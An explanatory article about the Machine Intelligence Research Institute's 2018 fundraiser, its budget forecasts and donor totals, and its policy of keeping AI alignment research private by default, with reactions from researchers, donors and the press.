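# MIRI's 2018 Fundraiser and Its Policy of Keeping Research Private by Default

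## What did the 2018 fundraiser ask for, and did MIRI get it?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, founded in 2000. In 2018 its staff did mathematical and computer science research on AI alignment, the problem of making very capable AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. On 22 November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its results private unless it decided to release them. Four days later it opened its annual fundraiser, with targets of $500,000 and $1.2 million. By 31 December, when the fundraiser closed, MIRI had raised $946,981 from 345 donors, which met the first target but was $253,019 short of the second.

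Malo Bourgon, then MIRI's chief operating officer, signed the fundraising appeal, *MIRI's 2018 Fundraiser* (MIRI, 2018). Nate Soares, then executive director, is bylined on the research announcement, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He calls it an amalgam by several MIRI staff, and says that he endorses all of it and wrote a good part of it himself.

### What MIRI worked on

MIRI worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that reasons across domains at or above human level. Soares saw AGI as a likely cause of existential catastrophe, especially if developers build it with brute-force methods that are hard to interpret. MIRI kept results private partly because it feared accidentally speeding up capabilities research, the work that makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

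Its older and mostly public programme, Agent Foundations, goes back to a research agenda of 2014. Textbook models of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. Such an agent can model the environment in every detail and never has to reason about itself. As Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out, a real agent has none of these comforts. It sits inside the world it acts on, its model of the world has to fit within that world, and it consists of parts that can change or pull against each other. MIRI sorted the resulting problems into four groups:

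- decision theory, or how such an agent should compare actions it might take;
- embedded world-models, or how it can represent a world larger than itself;
- robust delegation, or how it can hand a task to another agent (a successor, say) and trust the result;
- subsystem alignment, or how to stop its own parts from pursuing other goals.

In 2017 MIRI added a second programme, largely private, in which researchers build software to test their intuitions about the same confusions. They wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language popular with people who care about mathematical guarantees. Soares wrote that MIRI had previously known how to speed up its research only by adding a rather unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new programme. MIRI could now use many more people, so it needed a larger budget.

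### The budget and the two targets

MIRI spent $2.1 million in 2017 and expected to spend about $3.5 million in 2018. For 2019, Bourgon forecast "business-as-usual" spending of $4.4 million to $5.5 million, with a point estimate of $4.8 million. This excluded one-time costs, mainly a move to larger offices, which was likely to be very expensive and whose timing was hard to predict.

Bourgon then applied the rule that MIRI should raise enough each year to pay for the next. Between 1 January and 25 November 2018, MIRI took in about $4.3 million, not counting money earmarked for AI Impacts, an independent research group that MIRI housed. MIRI's mainline target was another $0.5 million, which would bring the year's income to $4.8 million, the point estimate for the 2019 budget. Its accelerated growth target was $1.2 million in total, which would bring the year's income to $5.5 million, the top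 of the budget range. Raising $100,000 would have reached the bottom of the range. Bourgon considered listing that as a "Target 0.5" but decided that such a small number would mislead donors about the size of the budget.

MIRI was only $500,000 short because of several large gifts. *Summer MIRI Updates* (MIRI, 2018) had reported $1.02 million from an anonymous Canadian investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum and $489,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund. The steadiest income came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker, whose *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) records a grant of $3.75 million over three years. That is $1.25 million a year, roughly a quarter of the 2019 point estimate.

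MIRI also had about 1.5 years of reserves, or roughly $7.2 million at $4.8 million a year, so a weak December would not have threatened salaries in 2019. The targets measured whether MIRI's income was keeping up with its growth, not the sum it needed to stay open.

Bourgon's model combined an estimated range for each major category of spending. A sensitivity analysis (varying the inputs to see which ones change the result) showed that almost all the uncertainty in the forecast came from the number of new research staff. This is to be expected when salaries dominate the budget, since MIRI knew what its present staff cost but not how many people would join or when. Bourgon acknowledged that the model treated its inputs as independent, which they sometimes are not, and that it ignored the likelihood that MIRI would spend more if it raised more.

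### Hiring, and what the 2017 surplus had paid for

The hiring plan dated from the 2017 fundraiser post, in which MIRI (2017) set a goal of adding around ten research staff over the next two years, mostly software engineers. By late November 2018 it had added two, and Bourgon still thought hiring ten was "doable (though ambitious)". The summer post had introduced Buck Shlegeris, formerly a software engineer at PayPal, and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who came from the self-driving car company Cruise Automation.

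MIRI was recruiting widely, and Soares asked for people who think naturally in maths or code and program at the level of a strong Google engineer. Applicants didn't need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience, but they had to work in Berkeley to join the projects that MIRI found most exciting. Hiring for Agent Foundations continued much more slowly, mostly among people the staff already knew from online forums, visits and summer programmes.

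Two days into the fundraiser, MIRI announced a better-known recruit, Edward Kmett. Kmett had popularised "lenses" in Haskell, a tool for accessing and changing one part of a larger data structure, and maintained many of the language's libraries. MIRI (2018) said that a long-time donor, Jaan Tallinn, was providing the initial funding. Kmett would split his time between recruiting and his own project, a language and infrastructure for writing complex programs with known properties. MIRI acknowledged that this project was separate from the 2017 research programme and outside its core focus. Kmett was valuable to the plan largely because he could draw other functional programmers to MIRI.

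MIRI paid for much of the recruiting with money it had not expected to have. According to MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018), it raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times the 2016 total, and about 42% of the 2017 money came in cryptocurrency during a boom in that market. Bourgon told donors in some detail how MIRI had spent the surplus, presumably because the best argument for giving beyond the targets was that MIRI had used the last windfall well.

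The most visible item was a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists, which MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a neighbouring nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Each lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all expenses. Participants discussed AI risk and learned about the work of MIRI and other safety teams, while the staff got to know them as possible colleagues. The first workshop took place in February 2018, and seven more followed that year. By November, the workshops had led to one full-time research hire and around ten candidates with good prospects of joining in 2019.

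MIRI also raised salaries. Some staff had asked for low pay in earlier years to keep costs down, and Bourgon argued that this no longer made sense for an organisation of MIRI's size. MIRI could offer competitive pay to senior engineers such as Kmett, and it ran a larger summer internship programme than it otherwise would have. In its later review of 2018, MIRI estimated that nine research interns, who stayed about two and a half months each, cost roughly $170,000. It spent about another $300,000 securing, renovating and fitting out a new office in Berkeley. MIRI had to pay to hold the space because it came on the market before MIRI was ready to move, and to renovate it because its very open layout did not suit the researchers.

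### What donors gave

The total of $946,981 rose slightly as late gifts came in. MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) gives $951,817 from 348 donors. Either total is more than halfway from the mainline target to the accelerated growth target.

The 2018 fundraiser brought in far less than the previous year's because an unpredictable boom in cryptocurrency donations had ended. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that the 2017 fundraiser raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, double the highest of its three targets. Cryptocurrency made up 66% of that money, including $763,970 from Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum, but only about 6% of the 2018 money. The number of donors barely changed between the two years, while the average gift fell from about $7,000 to about $2,700. Excluding cryptocurrency, MIRI's support held steady, at roughly $850,000 in 2017 and $895,000 in 2018.

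Matching campaigns, in which a sponsor adds to what donors give, supplied about 37% of the 2018 total. Without the matching funds, the total would have been around $600,000, still above the mainline target, though some people may have given only because of the match.

The largest was the Double Up Drive, organised by Dan Smith and other professional poker players. It offered $200,000 to match gifts to MIRI and to Raising for Effective Giving, the charity that administered the drive. The pool ran out a day early, another sponsor covered the last day, and MIRI's donors received $229,000 in matches. The drive probably helped a slow campaign finish well. In mid-December, MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) announced that the fundraiser had passed half of its $500,000 target, with $136,000 in matching money still available.

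On Giving Tuesday, 27 November, Facebook and PayPal matched donations to any nonprofit on Facebook one for one, up to a total of $7 million. The matching money ran out within 16 seconds. By then, 11 MIRI donors had made 20 donations totalling $40,072. Volunteers had organised to help donors in the effective altruism movement give quickly enough to be matched. The *EA Giving Tuesday Donation Matching Initiative 2018 Retrospective* estimates that the organising team spent 330 hours on the effort.

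WeTrust, a cryptocurrency company, ran a smaller campaign with a more interesting design. It used a scheme by Glen Weyl, Zoë Hitzig and Buterin that rewards the number of donors as well as the sum they give. In its basic form, a charity's entitlement is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts:

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

A single $100 gift entitles the charity to $100, while four $25 gifts entitle it to (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)², or $400, with the sponsor's pool paying the difference as far as it can. WeTrust's exact version of the formula was unclear, so some MIRI supporters spent time working it out. MIRI drew 64 qualifying donations, against 22 for the runner-up, and took over 91% of the matching money. The campaign still brought in only a little over $31,000, and donors' employers added twice as much through ordinary workplace matching.

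### How the forecasts held up

Donors in 2018 gave on the basis of a forecast, which we can check against later figures. The tax filings on ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* page give a second measure of spending, though their accounting differs somewhat from that of MIRI's own reviews. For instance, the filings spread the cost of renovations over several years, while the reviews count it all at once.

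| Year | Forecast of December 2017 | Forecast of November 2018 | MIRI's later figure | Tax filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8M | about $3.5M | just over $3.75M | $3.66M |
| 2019 | $3.5M | $4.4M–$5.5M (point estimate $4.8M) | around $6M | $6.05M |

MIRI spent more than every forecast. Its 2018 spending was about a third higher than it had planned a year earlier, and a quarter of a million dollars higher than it estimated in late November, with five weeks of the year left. Bourgon had a fair explanation for most of the 2018 gap, since the 2017 windfall arrived after the plan and MIRI chose to spend some of it. Extra funding is a weaker explanation for the 2019 gap, because MIRI raised less than the accelerated growth target and still spent more than the top of the range.

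A rush of hiring did not push costs up either. MIRI's review of 2018 lists three new research staff for the year: Weinstein-Raun, Kmett and James Payor, a programmer from a software startup. (It omits Shlegeris, whom MIRI had introduced as a new hire that September.) In the same review, MIRI lowered its estimate of the likely total for the two years from ten to between six and eight. In its 2019 fundraiser post, MIRI (2019) reported eight, with a ninth due to start in February 2020 and bring the research team to 20. That is a good result for a goal its author had called ambitious, but MIRI still hired fewer people than planned and spent more than forecast.

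Higher pay probably explains part of the difference. In the tax filings, salaries and wages outside the executive group rose from $1.61 million in 2018 to $2.80 million in 2019. Kmett alone earned $428,513 of that, more than three times Soares's salary. A model that attributes nearly all its variance to the number of hires can be wrong if each hire costs more than assumed. The comparison is also a little unfair to Bourgon, whose range excluded one-time costs, while the $6 million was total spending. MIRI said the figure fell outside the range but matched the higher end of estimates that staff had revised early in 2019.

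By Bourgon's own rule, the fundraiser succeeded at the time but fell short in hindsight. MIRI raised just over $5.1 million in all of 2018, which covered the $4.8 million it expected to need but not the $6 million it later spent. Its tax filing for 2019 shows a deficit of $1.29 million.

MIRI covered the difference from its reserves, and its next fundraiser did not replenish them. It asked for $1 million in December 2019 and raised $601,120, according to MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review*. No single gift exceeded $100,000. MIRI offered eight possible reasons without ranking them, including low cryptocurrency prices, changes in US tax law, and donors' trouble with the nondisclosure policy. It entered 2020 with 1.2 to 1.4 years of reserves and did not hold another fundraiser until December 2025.

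## What did "nondisclosed by default" mean, and why did MIRI choose it?

"Nondisclosed by default" meant that most results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results" (MIRI, 2018). MIRI would usually decide to release a result because it expected a specific safety benefit. Most research institutes publish a result unless someone has a reason to hold it back. MIRI reversed this default, so a result stayed private if nobody got round to discussing it. Soares did not specify who would decide, or how soon.

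MIRI was also a little inconsistent about what the policy covered. Soares applied it to most of MIRI's research. In the fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) tied it to the 2017 research programme, while MIRI's *2018 in Review* (2019) calls it a policy for "our research overall". In practice, MIRI withheld the technical details of the 2017 programme and kept publishing some Agent Foundations work, including a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which modelling the other player lowers a player's own payoff. Scott Garrabrant, who led Agent Foundations, had expected MIRI to keep less of its 2018 research private than it did.

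MIRI began withholding a growing share of its results in early 2017, before it announced the policy. It told supporters in *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) that some exploratory work would stay private at least through late 2017, partly to avoid bringing AGI closer and partly to spare researchers from weighing the safety of every new result. MIRI planned to review this temporary arrangement that autumn, but by November 2018 it had become the default, with no end date.

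### The research that stayed private

Soares described the 2017 research programme only in outline. Its most ambitious part was a search for new foundations for optimisation that could serve as an alternative to gradient descent, the method used to train almost all modern machine learning systems. A neural network trained this way starts with very many adjustable numbers, set more or less at random. The training software measures the error in the network's output, calculates whether a small increase or decrease in each number would reduce that error, adjusts all the numbers slightly, and repeats. The finished network may be very good at its task, but nobody chose the procedure it uses, and it is hard to work out that procedure from the numbers.

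MIRI wanted a method that would apply as broadly as gradient descent but produce systems that people could understand and direct from the start. It wasn't trying to compete on speed or efficiency. Soares admitted that many ways of seeking such a method are "shallow, foolish, or otherwise doomed", but he thought MIRI's approach had a chance.

MIRI also looked for parts of cognition that could be transparent as cognition, so that someone inspecting the system could follow its reasoning. Early AI researchers had achieved a kind of transparency by writing symbols and rules by hand. MIRI wanted to avoid returning to that approach while keeping its work connected to the less explicit processing that neural networks do. Staff also ran software experiments on alignment problems that they considered deeper than any previously put into a computational environment.

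Haskell suited the programme partly because of its type system. Types describe the kind of input and output each part of a program has, and Haskell's compiler rejects programs whose types don't match. Soares advertised this to recruits as clear feedback in a field that has little of it, since code either type-checks or doesn't. When MIRI announced Kmett's appointment, it said it wanted people like him because it expected future engineers to struggle mainly with AI building blocks that weren't transparent enough, and it doubted that refining or scaling up standard techniques would fix this.

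The ideas came from Soares, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a forerunner of the programme about three years earlier. Soares mentioned only one concrete result, a solution to the original "tiling agents" problem from Agent Foundations, which he had stumbled across while working on the new research. The problem concerns how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. He expected most outsiders to regard the programme as academic, and warned that its algorithms would not soon be sorting pictures of cats.

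### Deconfusion

MIRI therefore needed another measure of progress, and used deconfusion. Soares defined this roughly as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". His example was infinity. At ten, he wondered how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if you subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to give 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity too.

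Georg Cantor cleared up much of the confusion in the nineteenth century. He defined two collections as having the same size if you can pair off their members with none left over. If you add eight items to the front of an endless list, you can still pair the new list with the old one by shifting everything along eight places, so the size has not changed. Subtraction has no consistent meaning for infinite sizes, which rules out the step that gave 8 = 0. Soares had learned the modern concepts by age twenty, though he was not as good a mathematician as Cantor. Deconfusion may take a great mathematician the first time, but ordinary students can then learn the resulting concepts from a book.

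Soares thought alignment needed work of this kind because developers could reach AGI without understanding it, much as evolution produced human brains. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet humans enjoy ice cream and use birth control. Training might likewise produce an AI system whose goals differ from those its developers selected for. Soares could describe this danger only loosely. He could say that AlphaGo, the program that beat top players at the board game Go, seems safe partly because it reasons about a board and not about the world. But he couldn't explain exactly what reasoning about the world involves, or why a hunter-gatherer's muddled picture of a forest full of spirits counts as such reasoning when thinking about a chessboard doesn't.

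In *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, Kwa (2023) recalled how researchers tried to resolve such confusions on a later project that Soares mentored. They took an intuition that something was possible and a competing intuition that it was impossible, then worked through concrete cases and tried to prove theorems until the conflict went away. In MIRI's 2019 fundraiser post (MIRI, 2019), Soares cited an example of progress, the discovery that order theory, the mathematics of ranking and precedence, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated.

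The case for privacy relied heavily on another of Soares's examples, Michael Faraday. Faraday discovered many electromagnetic phenomena, guided by an intuition he could convey only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday's work and, in Soares's telling, expressed it in three lines of equations. Soares thought that MIRI was still at Faraday's stage and that most scientists could reasonably skip its notes and wait for the equations.

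But Maxwell could write the equations because he had Faraday's work to read. The example supports Soares's point that Faraday didn't need to promote his notebooks, which is a much weaker claim than saying he should have kept them private. Soares added that this kind of advance often comes from small communities, and he was willing to share unfinished ideas with an outside project that MIRI trusted. Apart from that exception, MIRI was betting that the person who formalized its ideas would be on its own staff.

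### Little use to outsiders, and costly to explain

Soares said he was describing his beliefs, not giving an argument that should lead any rational person to the same policy. He had some evidence that outsiders gained little from MIRI's early work. Machine learning researchers weren't using logical induction, MIRI's method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them.

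Soares took some of the blame for this. He knew of no academic AI venue for papers whose point was that the researchers had become slightly less confused, so his own papers had explained the confusion poorly. This problem supports writing differently at least as much as it supports publishing less.

A public paper soon showed that outsiders could use MIRI's conceptual work. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which Garrabrant wrote with Evan Hubinger, then a MIRI intern, and three outside collaborators, examines what happens when training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own. MIRI was "extremely happy" with the conversations and research that followed elsewhere. The paper was much more polished than a laboratory notebook, so Soares could still have been right about rough notes, but he was too pessimistic if he meant conceptual work in general.

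The argument that exposition takes too much time is weaker. Soares thought MIRI would reach the important insights sooner if researchers did not have to explain themselves to a wide audience. Yet in a footnote to its 2017 strategy update, MIRI had judged that the benefits of the writing process and the papers would often outweigh the effort of writing up results. Soares also noted that writing the logical induction paper had further deconfused its authors, and MIRI later credited *Risks from Learned Optimization* with clarifying its thinking. Researchers can write for colleagues without publishing, but they then have less need to spell out assumptions those colleagues share.

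### The fear of helping capabilities research

In a discussion under MIRI's (2025) fundraiser post, the only reason an employee gave for the policy was fear of accelerating progress towards superintelligence. Soares had explained this fear in 2018 with two analogies.

One is interval arithmetic. Computers normally store a number such as √2 to a fixed number of digits, and the rounding errors can build up over a long calculation. In interval arithmetic, the computer instead stores a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up so that the true answer always lies between them. To three decimal places, for example, the square root of the interval from 2 to 3 is the interval from 1.414 to 1.733. This new way of doing arithmetic provides a useful guarantee, but it doesn't make calculations faster, so it can't speed up the training of neural networks. If MIRI's insights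 were like this, MIRI should spread them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

Probability theory is riskier by this standard. Researchers relied on probability and statistics to develop machine learning, and they still think about their algorithms in those terms, even though probability theory can't identify a picture of a cat on its own and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much. If MIRI's insights were like probability theory, publishing them might do more harm than good. Soares thought it was very difficult to predict what a given insight would lead to, so he favoured caution and potentially very long delays.

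Soares could point to deep scientific ideas that had found unexpected uses, but he gave no example of a MIRI result that had helped capabilities research. MIRI was also cautious about work that looked harmless. Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and president of the Center for Applied Rationality, recalled that staff "tried paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before they released it, even though it involved no practical engineering.

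The fear is more plausible for the 2017 research programme. If MIRI had found a broadly applicable alternative to gradient descent, it could easily have interested people who only wanted more powerful AI. The fear is harder to reconcile with the claim that outsiders had little use for early insights, because notes that baffle alignment researchers will probably baffle capabilities researchers too. Soares could reply that dangerous applications might take five or ten years to appear, but alignment researchers would have had just as long to find good ones.

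Secrecy would have achieved little if deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, because MIRI's ideas would have had little time to influence capabilities research. Most of their value would then have come from applying them directly to deep learning systems. Many MIRI staff considered such short timelines at least plausible, but they disagreed, and Soares was unwilling to choose a course that was safe only if AGI was close.

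That was a reasonable hedge, because in 2017 MIRI still thought there was a medium-to-high probability that nobody would have built AGI by 2035. But Soares also justified the policy by saying that MIRI was in a hurry, and the less time there was before AGI, the less MIRI had to fear from publishing.

### Researchers who censor themselves

The best-supported reason is that expecting to share ideas can inhibit researchers' thinking. Soares reported that many researchers, himself included, flinched away from ideas whose implications for capabilities they had not yet thought through. They had rarely done so because it takes a lot of effort. Researchers who look only for alignment ideas they can share with everybody also give up all the ideas that are only probably safe, and Soares suspected that these included most of the deep ones.

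MIRI had tried closed retreats and research rooms as a remedy, where everyone knew that ideas would not leave except perhaps after a "lengthy and irritating bureaucratic process". Researchers reported that they could think more freely and brainstorm more widely there. Under the new policy, they could share an idea with colleagues first and worry about its safety only if someone wanted to release it. Soares thought this helped even when the worry turned out to be silly.

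These reports are real evidence, but limited. Soares gave no figures and no comparison with open retreats, which would also have taken people away from their usual distractions. The reports describe how freely people thought but do not show whether they had better ideas. MIRI had also contributed to the self-censorship, since Soares wrote that it encouraged a conservative security mindset among its staff. A group less worried about leaks would have censored itself less to begin with.

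The remedy also depended on researchers sharing ideas freely inside MIRI, which they did not always do. On the project that Kwa joined in 2022, Soares withheld most of his detailed models even from the team he was mentoring, because he thought the models were close to capabilities insights. That was a small project several years later, but it shows that keeping research private did not remove the need to judge ideas before sharing them with colleagues.

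Soares added that isolation helps people focus, though he did not consider this a major reason. He wrote that early-stage science was often done by solitary or geographically isolated people, and that many startup founders find it useful to work in secret at first. In closed rooms, staff had noticed how much effort they normally spent imagining what others would think of their work. The historical pattern is easy to overstate, because people remember the isolated scientists who succeeded. Kmett, whose MIRI project lay outside the 2017 research programme, said that some of his work didn't seem to go well "behind closed doors" because he needed much more outside feedback.

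### Deciding later

Publication can't be undone, so Soares wanted MIRI to wait until it knew more before deciding whether to publish a result. It could then choose which findings to develop and who should see them, perhaps only other closed safety groups or organisations with a strong commitment to the common good. He acknowledged that waiting gives other researchers less time to build on a result, and that someone may waste effort rediscovering it.

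He did not discuss how hard the later decision might be, since by then other ideas may depend on the one withheld. Kwa's team, for example, could share its own ideas at its discretion but needed Soares's approval to share his. Because the purpose of the project was to absorb Soares's way of thinking, its ideas and his were difficult to separate. Before releasing anything, the team would have needed a long conversation about which insights had led to which others, and this discouraged them from sharing anything.

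### The costs MIRI accepted

Soares listed five costs and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract and evaluate new researchers, because it would have fewer chances to try out collaborations.
- Outside researchers would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less feedback from visitors, remote scholars and researchers elsewhere.
- Fundraising would be harder, because donors could see less of the work they were paying for.
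- Keeping secrets would itself bring social costs and logistical overhead.

MIRI would work hard to offset the damage to recruitment, and Soares was not very worried about slowing outsiders down. He expected the other three drawbacks to affect MIRI more or less in full. He also regretted losing collaborations with the few outsiders who were trying to resolve the same confusions, but could offer them little beyond an invitation to get in touch or join the team.

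These drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting the policy years earlier. Soares thought MIRI could now accept them because outreach had become less important to its work and money was less scarce. Before a 2015 conference of AI researchers on safety in Puerto Rico, MIRI had been one of the few groups making the case for AI risk. By 2018, he estimated, outreach and field-building made up a large majority of the research activity inspired by concern about AGI, so MIRI could leave that work to others and work directly on alignment. His confidence about money was more fragile because it depended a good deal on the 2017 cryptocurrency windfall. On balance, he expected the policy to speed up MIRI's research significantly.

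### Hubinger's exemption

Hubinger joined the staff in late 2019, after an internship at OpenAI, and announced that his research would remain public by default. He and MIRI had discussed the policy and agreed that his agenda was a reasonable exception. Hubinger believed that making AGI safe would take the work of a whole field, so he wanted to keep collaborating with researchers at other institutions. He would still check his results for possible harms before publishing them.

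Soares replied in a comment under the announcement that if everyone involved in a research programme thought it should obviously be public, then it should be, without much bureaucracy. He wanted the policy to protect researchers from having to decide about publication too early, and did not want it to override their considered judgement. MIRI's *December 2019 Newsletter* (2019) directed readers to his comment for an account of how nondisclosure worked.

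This is more relaxed than the 2018 wording, under which MIRI would usually release a result only if it expected a specific safety benefit. Researchers could now publish if they all agreed that doing so was obviously fine, though one doubtful colleague was enough to prevent that. Soares also warned that the incentives to publish in machine learning are so strong that many people would call their work obviously safe when the evidence didn't justify it.

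## How did researchers, donors and the press respond?

On 28 November 2018, two days into the fundraiser, the news site Axios covered the policy in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*. Computer scientists usually post their papers publicly online, often before peer review. Some had begun to question whether to do this with potentially dangerous work, and Axios called MIRI's decision "the most extreme reaction we've seen yet".

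Jack Clark, policy director of OpenAI, told Axios that MIRI's policy was useful "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. Such data mattered to OpenAI, then a research nonprofit, because it had predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would "reduce our traditional publishing in the future". Clark said OpenAI was still at an early stage of acting on that prediction. MIRI's experiment could provide only some of the data, because outsiders could see what happened to MIRI's hiring and fundraising, but not to its research, which the policy was supposed to improve.

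### What other researchers stood to lose

Bensinger (2018), in *On MIRI's new research directions*, linked to Soares's announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI alignment research. Most commenters who raised objections there also saw the point of the policy.

Ben Pace thought that keeping research closed by default was "a very bad strategy" for outreach and for building a field of AI alignment. He still found it sensible for MIRI, which planned to concentrate on research for at least a few years. This defence works only if MIRI could make progress without much help from a wider field, as Soares believed it could.

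Pace was also impressed by the argument that isolation helps people focus, which Soares had treated as minor. He quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck, who worked alone from 1945 to 1948 and said those years gave him lasting confidence in his ability. Grothendieck wrote that many of his more brilliant contemporaries had done beautiful work but never broken out of the framework they inherited. This is one man's recollection, and it fits MIRI's policy loosely, since Grothendieck joined the mathematical world after three years and MIRI's policy had no end date.

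Pace asked whether anyone else recognised Soares's picture of researchers flinching away from ideas they might not be able to share, and David Manheim said he did. He wrote that people in biosecurity avoid talking publicly about how to prevent some threats because the discussion could prompt bad actors to look into them. He acknowledged that the issues were different, but said that having to separate what you think about from what you discuss "imposes a real cost". Manheim's experience supports Soares's account of the problem more than his solution, because MIRI's policy let researchers speak more freely to colleagues but required them to be more careful with everyone else.

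Donald Hobson was worried about newcomers, arguing that if AGI was still fairly far off, many of the people who would make the breakthroughs were not yet researchers. Someone who might join MIRI in five years would already be reading its work, partly to see whether they could do it, and would arrive having thought along the right lines for years. He suggested that MIRI post ideas once it understood an area well enough to be confident they were safe, but not broadcast its discussions. If a paper would take too long, he thought MIRI could post the ideas in rough form, because "any rough scraps will still be read by the dedicated".

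This is a good answer to Soares's complaint that explaining things takes time, but not to his fear that MIRI couldn't tell which pieces of its research were safe to share. Newcomers could still read MIRI's Agent Foundations papers, but these would not prepare them for the 2017 research programme, where most of the jobs were.

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected for a more personal reason. He planned to write his dissertation on AI systems with limited agency, such as those that have little impact on their surroundings or accept correction, and he wrote that it would be frustrating to duplicate MIRI's insights about some new optimisation paradigm. He still understood the policy and thought it might be beneficial. Donors could also lose from such duplication. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund recommended $30,000 for Turner's thesis work and $50,000 for MIRI, so any overlap between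 the two projects would mean the fund was paying for some of the same ideas twice.

Duplication can also be useful. A commenter called John Maxwell described a NASA practice in which three teams independently write the same software and the finished system takes a majority vote, since the three versions are unlikely to share a bug. He suggested that independent alignment teams could catch one another's mistakes in a similar way. However, the method depends on comparing results, and nobody can compare an outside team's work with research that MIRI never releases.

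The thread contained a small example of the feedback MIRI was giving up by keeping research private. Soares had published a sentence that used the word "optimization", and Maxwell argued in response that MIRI was confusing itself by using the word in two senses. Machine learning researchers usually mean finding the highest or lowest value of a function, while MIRI sometimes meant an agent changing its environment to suit its preferences. Maxwell thought the two had little in common and that the algorithms for them were often quite different.

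Readers could only guess what the private research involved. Charlie Steiner wondered what an alternative to neural networks and gradient descent would look like. He doubted that any model that could recognise cats would be simple, then speculated about building one from reusable parts small enough for a person to understand, with few connections between them. He could not know whether MIRI had already tried this.

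### How donors could judge hidden work

Donors had to decide whether to pay for results they couldn't see, while other researchers could carry on without them. Donors were still asking MIRI about this in 2025 and 2026. The most thorough early discussion came from a pseudonymous reviewer with a background in institutional investment, who had donated to MIRI for many years and once been a summer fellow there. Each December the reviewer compared what AI safety organisations had produced with what they had spent, and posted the comparison on LessWrong and the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement.

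The reviewer judged organisations mainly by their papers, and in 2018 found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing", apart from a few posts and some papers led by other groups. This surprised the reviewer, who had expected a year earlier that MIRI would mostly add secret research to its existing programmes, not make nearly all of them secret. The reviewer also knew of something MIRI had decided in 2010 not to publish, for similar reasons. As far as the reviewer knew, MIRI had never released it and had perhaps forgotten it, which is a bad precedent for a policy of deciding later what to publish.

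The reviewer sympathized with the policy's aims. Safety research might require secrecy, the reviewer thought, and if so, it wasn't clear that anyone was much better suited to it than MIRI. Refusing to fund secret work would give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas, but charlatans could easily exploit donors who funded anyone claiming to have important secrets. MIRI might have published nothing because it had produced nothing publishable, because its staff enjoyed believing they had exciting secrets, or because they were doing something bad and did not want to get caught.

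The reviewer considered some ways out:

- Donors could rely on the researchers' character if they were impeccably moral people whose moral code donors understood and trusted. The reviewer did not think this was true of MIRI, or of many other organisations.
- Major donors could read the secret work and vouch for it to smaller ones. If MIRI was doing this, the reviewer wrote, it was keeping that secret too.
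- Employees might leak evidence of wrongdoing while keeping dangerous ideas to themselves. The reviewer raised this only as a hope.

The most practical option is to have a few trusted readers check the research, because it can then stay private. Small donors would still have to trust those readers, but donors trust expert reviewers in most fields.

The reviewer put the final decision in a simple letter-substitution cipher so that readers could reach their own conclusions first. The reviewer called MIRI's earlier work "groundbreaking" but could not "in good faith" give MIRI money in 2018 because of its lack of disclosure, and also because of its large budget and reserves. The reviewer gave instead to two groups that published their work, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute.

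The reviewer made the same decision in 2019. By then MIRI had published *Risks from Learned Optimization*, which the reviewer called excellent while still objecting to the secrecy, because history has many examples of talented, reclusive teams spending years on pointless work. To the reviewer, the apparent intelligence of MIRI's researchers suggested only that they believed their work was important.

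The 2019 review also raised a concern about feedback. Two academic philosophers had criticised functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how an agent should choose between actions. The reviewer thought most of their objections were mistaken, but was convinced that MIRI had misunderstood some of the academic work it argued against, and suspected that secrecy had made MIRI more isolated from academia. MIRI replied that a leading philosophy journal had recently accepted one of its decision theory papers. Secrecy can't have caused the original misunderstanding, because MIRI's decision theory work was public. But if MIRI made such mistakes in work that outsiders could read, it could easily make them in private work too.

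That year the reviewer planned to give some money to the Long-Term Future Fund, mainly to support small projects that individual donors could not easily find. The fund gave MIRI another $100,000 in 2020, so a little of the reviewer's money may have gone to MIRI anyway.

### Replies to the reviewer

A LessWrong commenter who had long endorsed donating to MIRI, and still did, replied that outsiders had never checked its research much. Most academics and companies had ignored MIRI even when it published freely. A few independent thinkers, such as the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had engaged with the work, but mostly to say that they didn't see why it would succeed. The commenter's confidence had always come from MIRI's broader reasoning about AI and from trust in its leaders, and secrecy had not changed that.

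The commenter also doubted that MIRI was using secrecy to hide a lack of results. MIRI had spent almost six months deciding whether to release logical induction, a real result, so it was already cautious when it had something to show. This is decent evidence that MIRI was sincere, but donors couldn't use it to judge whether MIRI had found anything comparable since. For that, the commenter relied on Soares's word that he had solved the original tiling agents problem.

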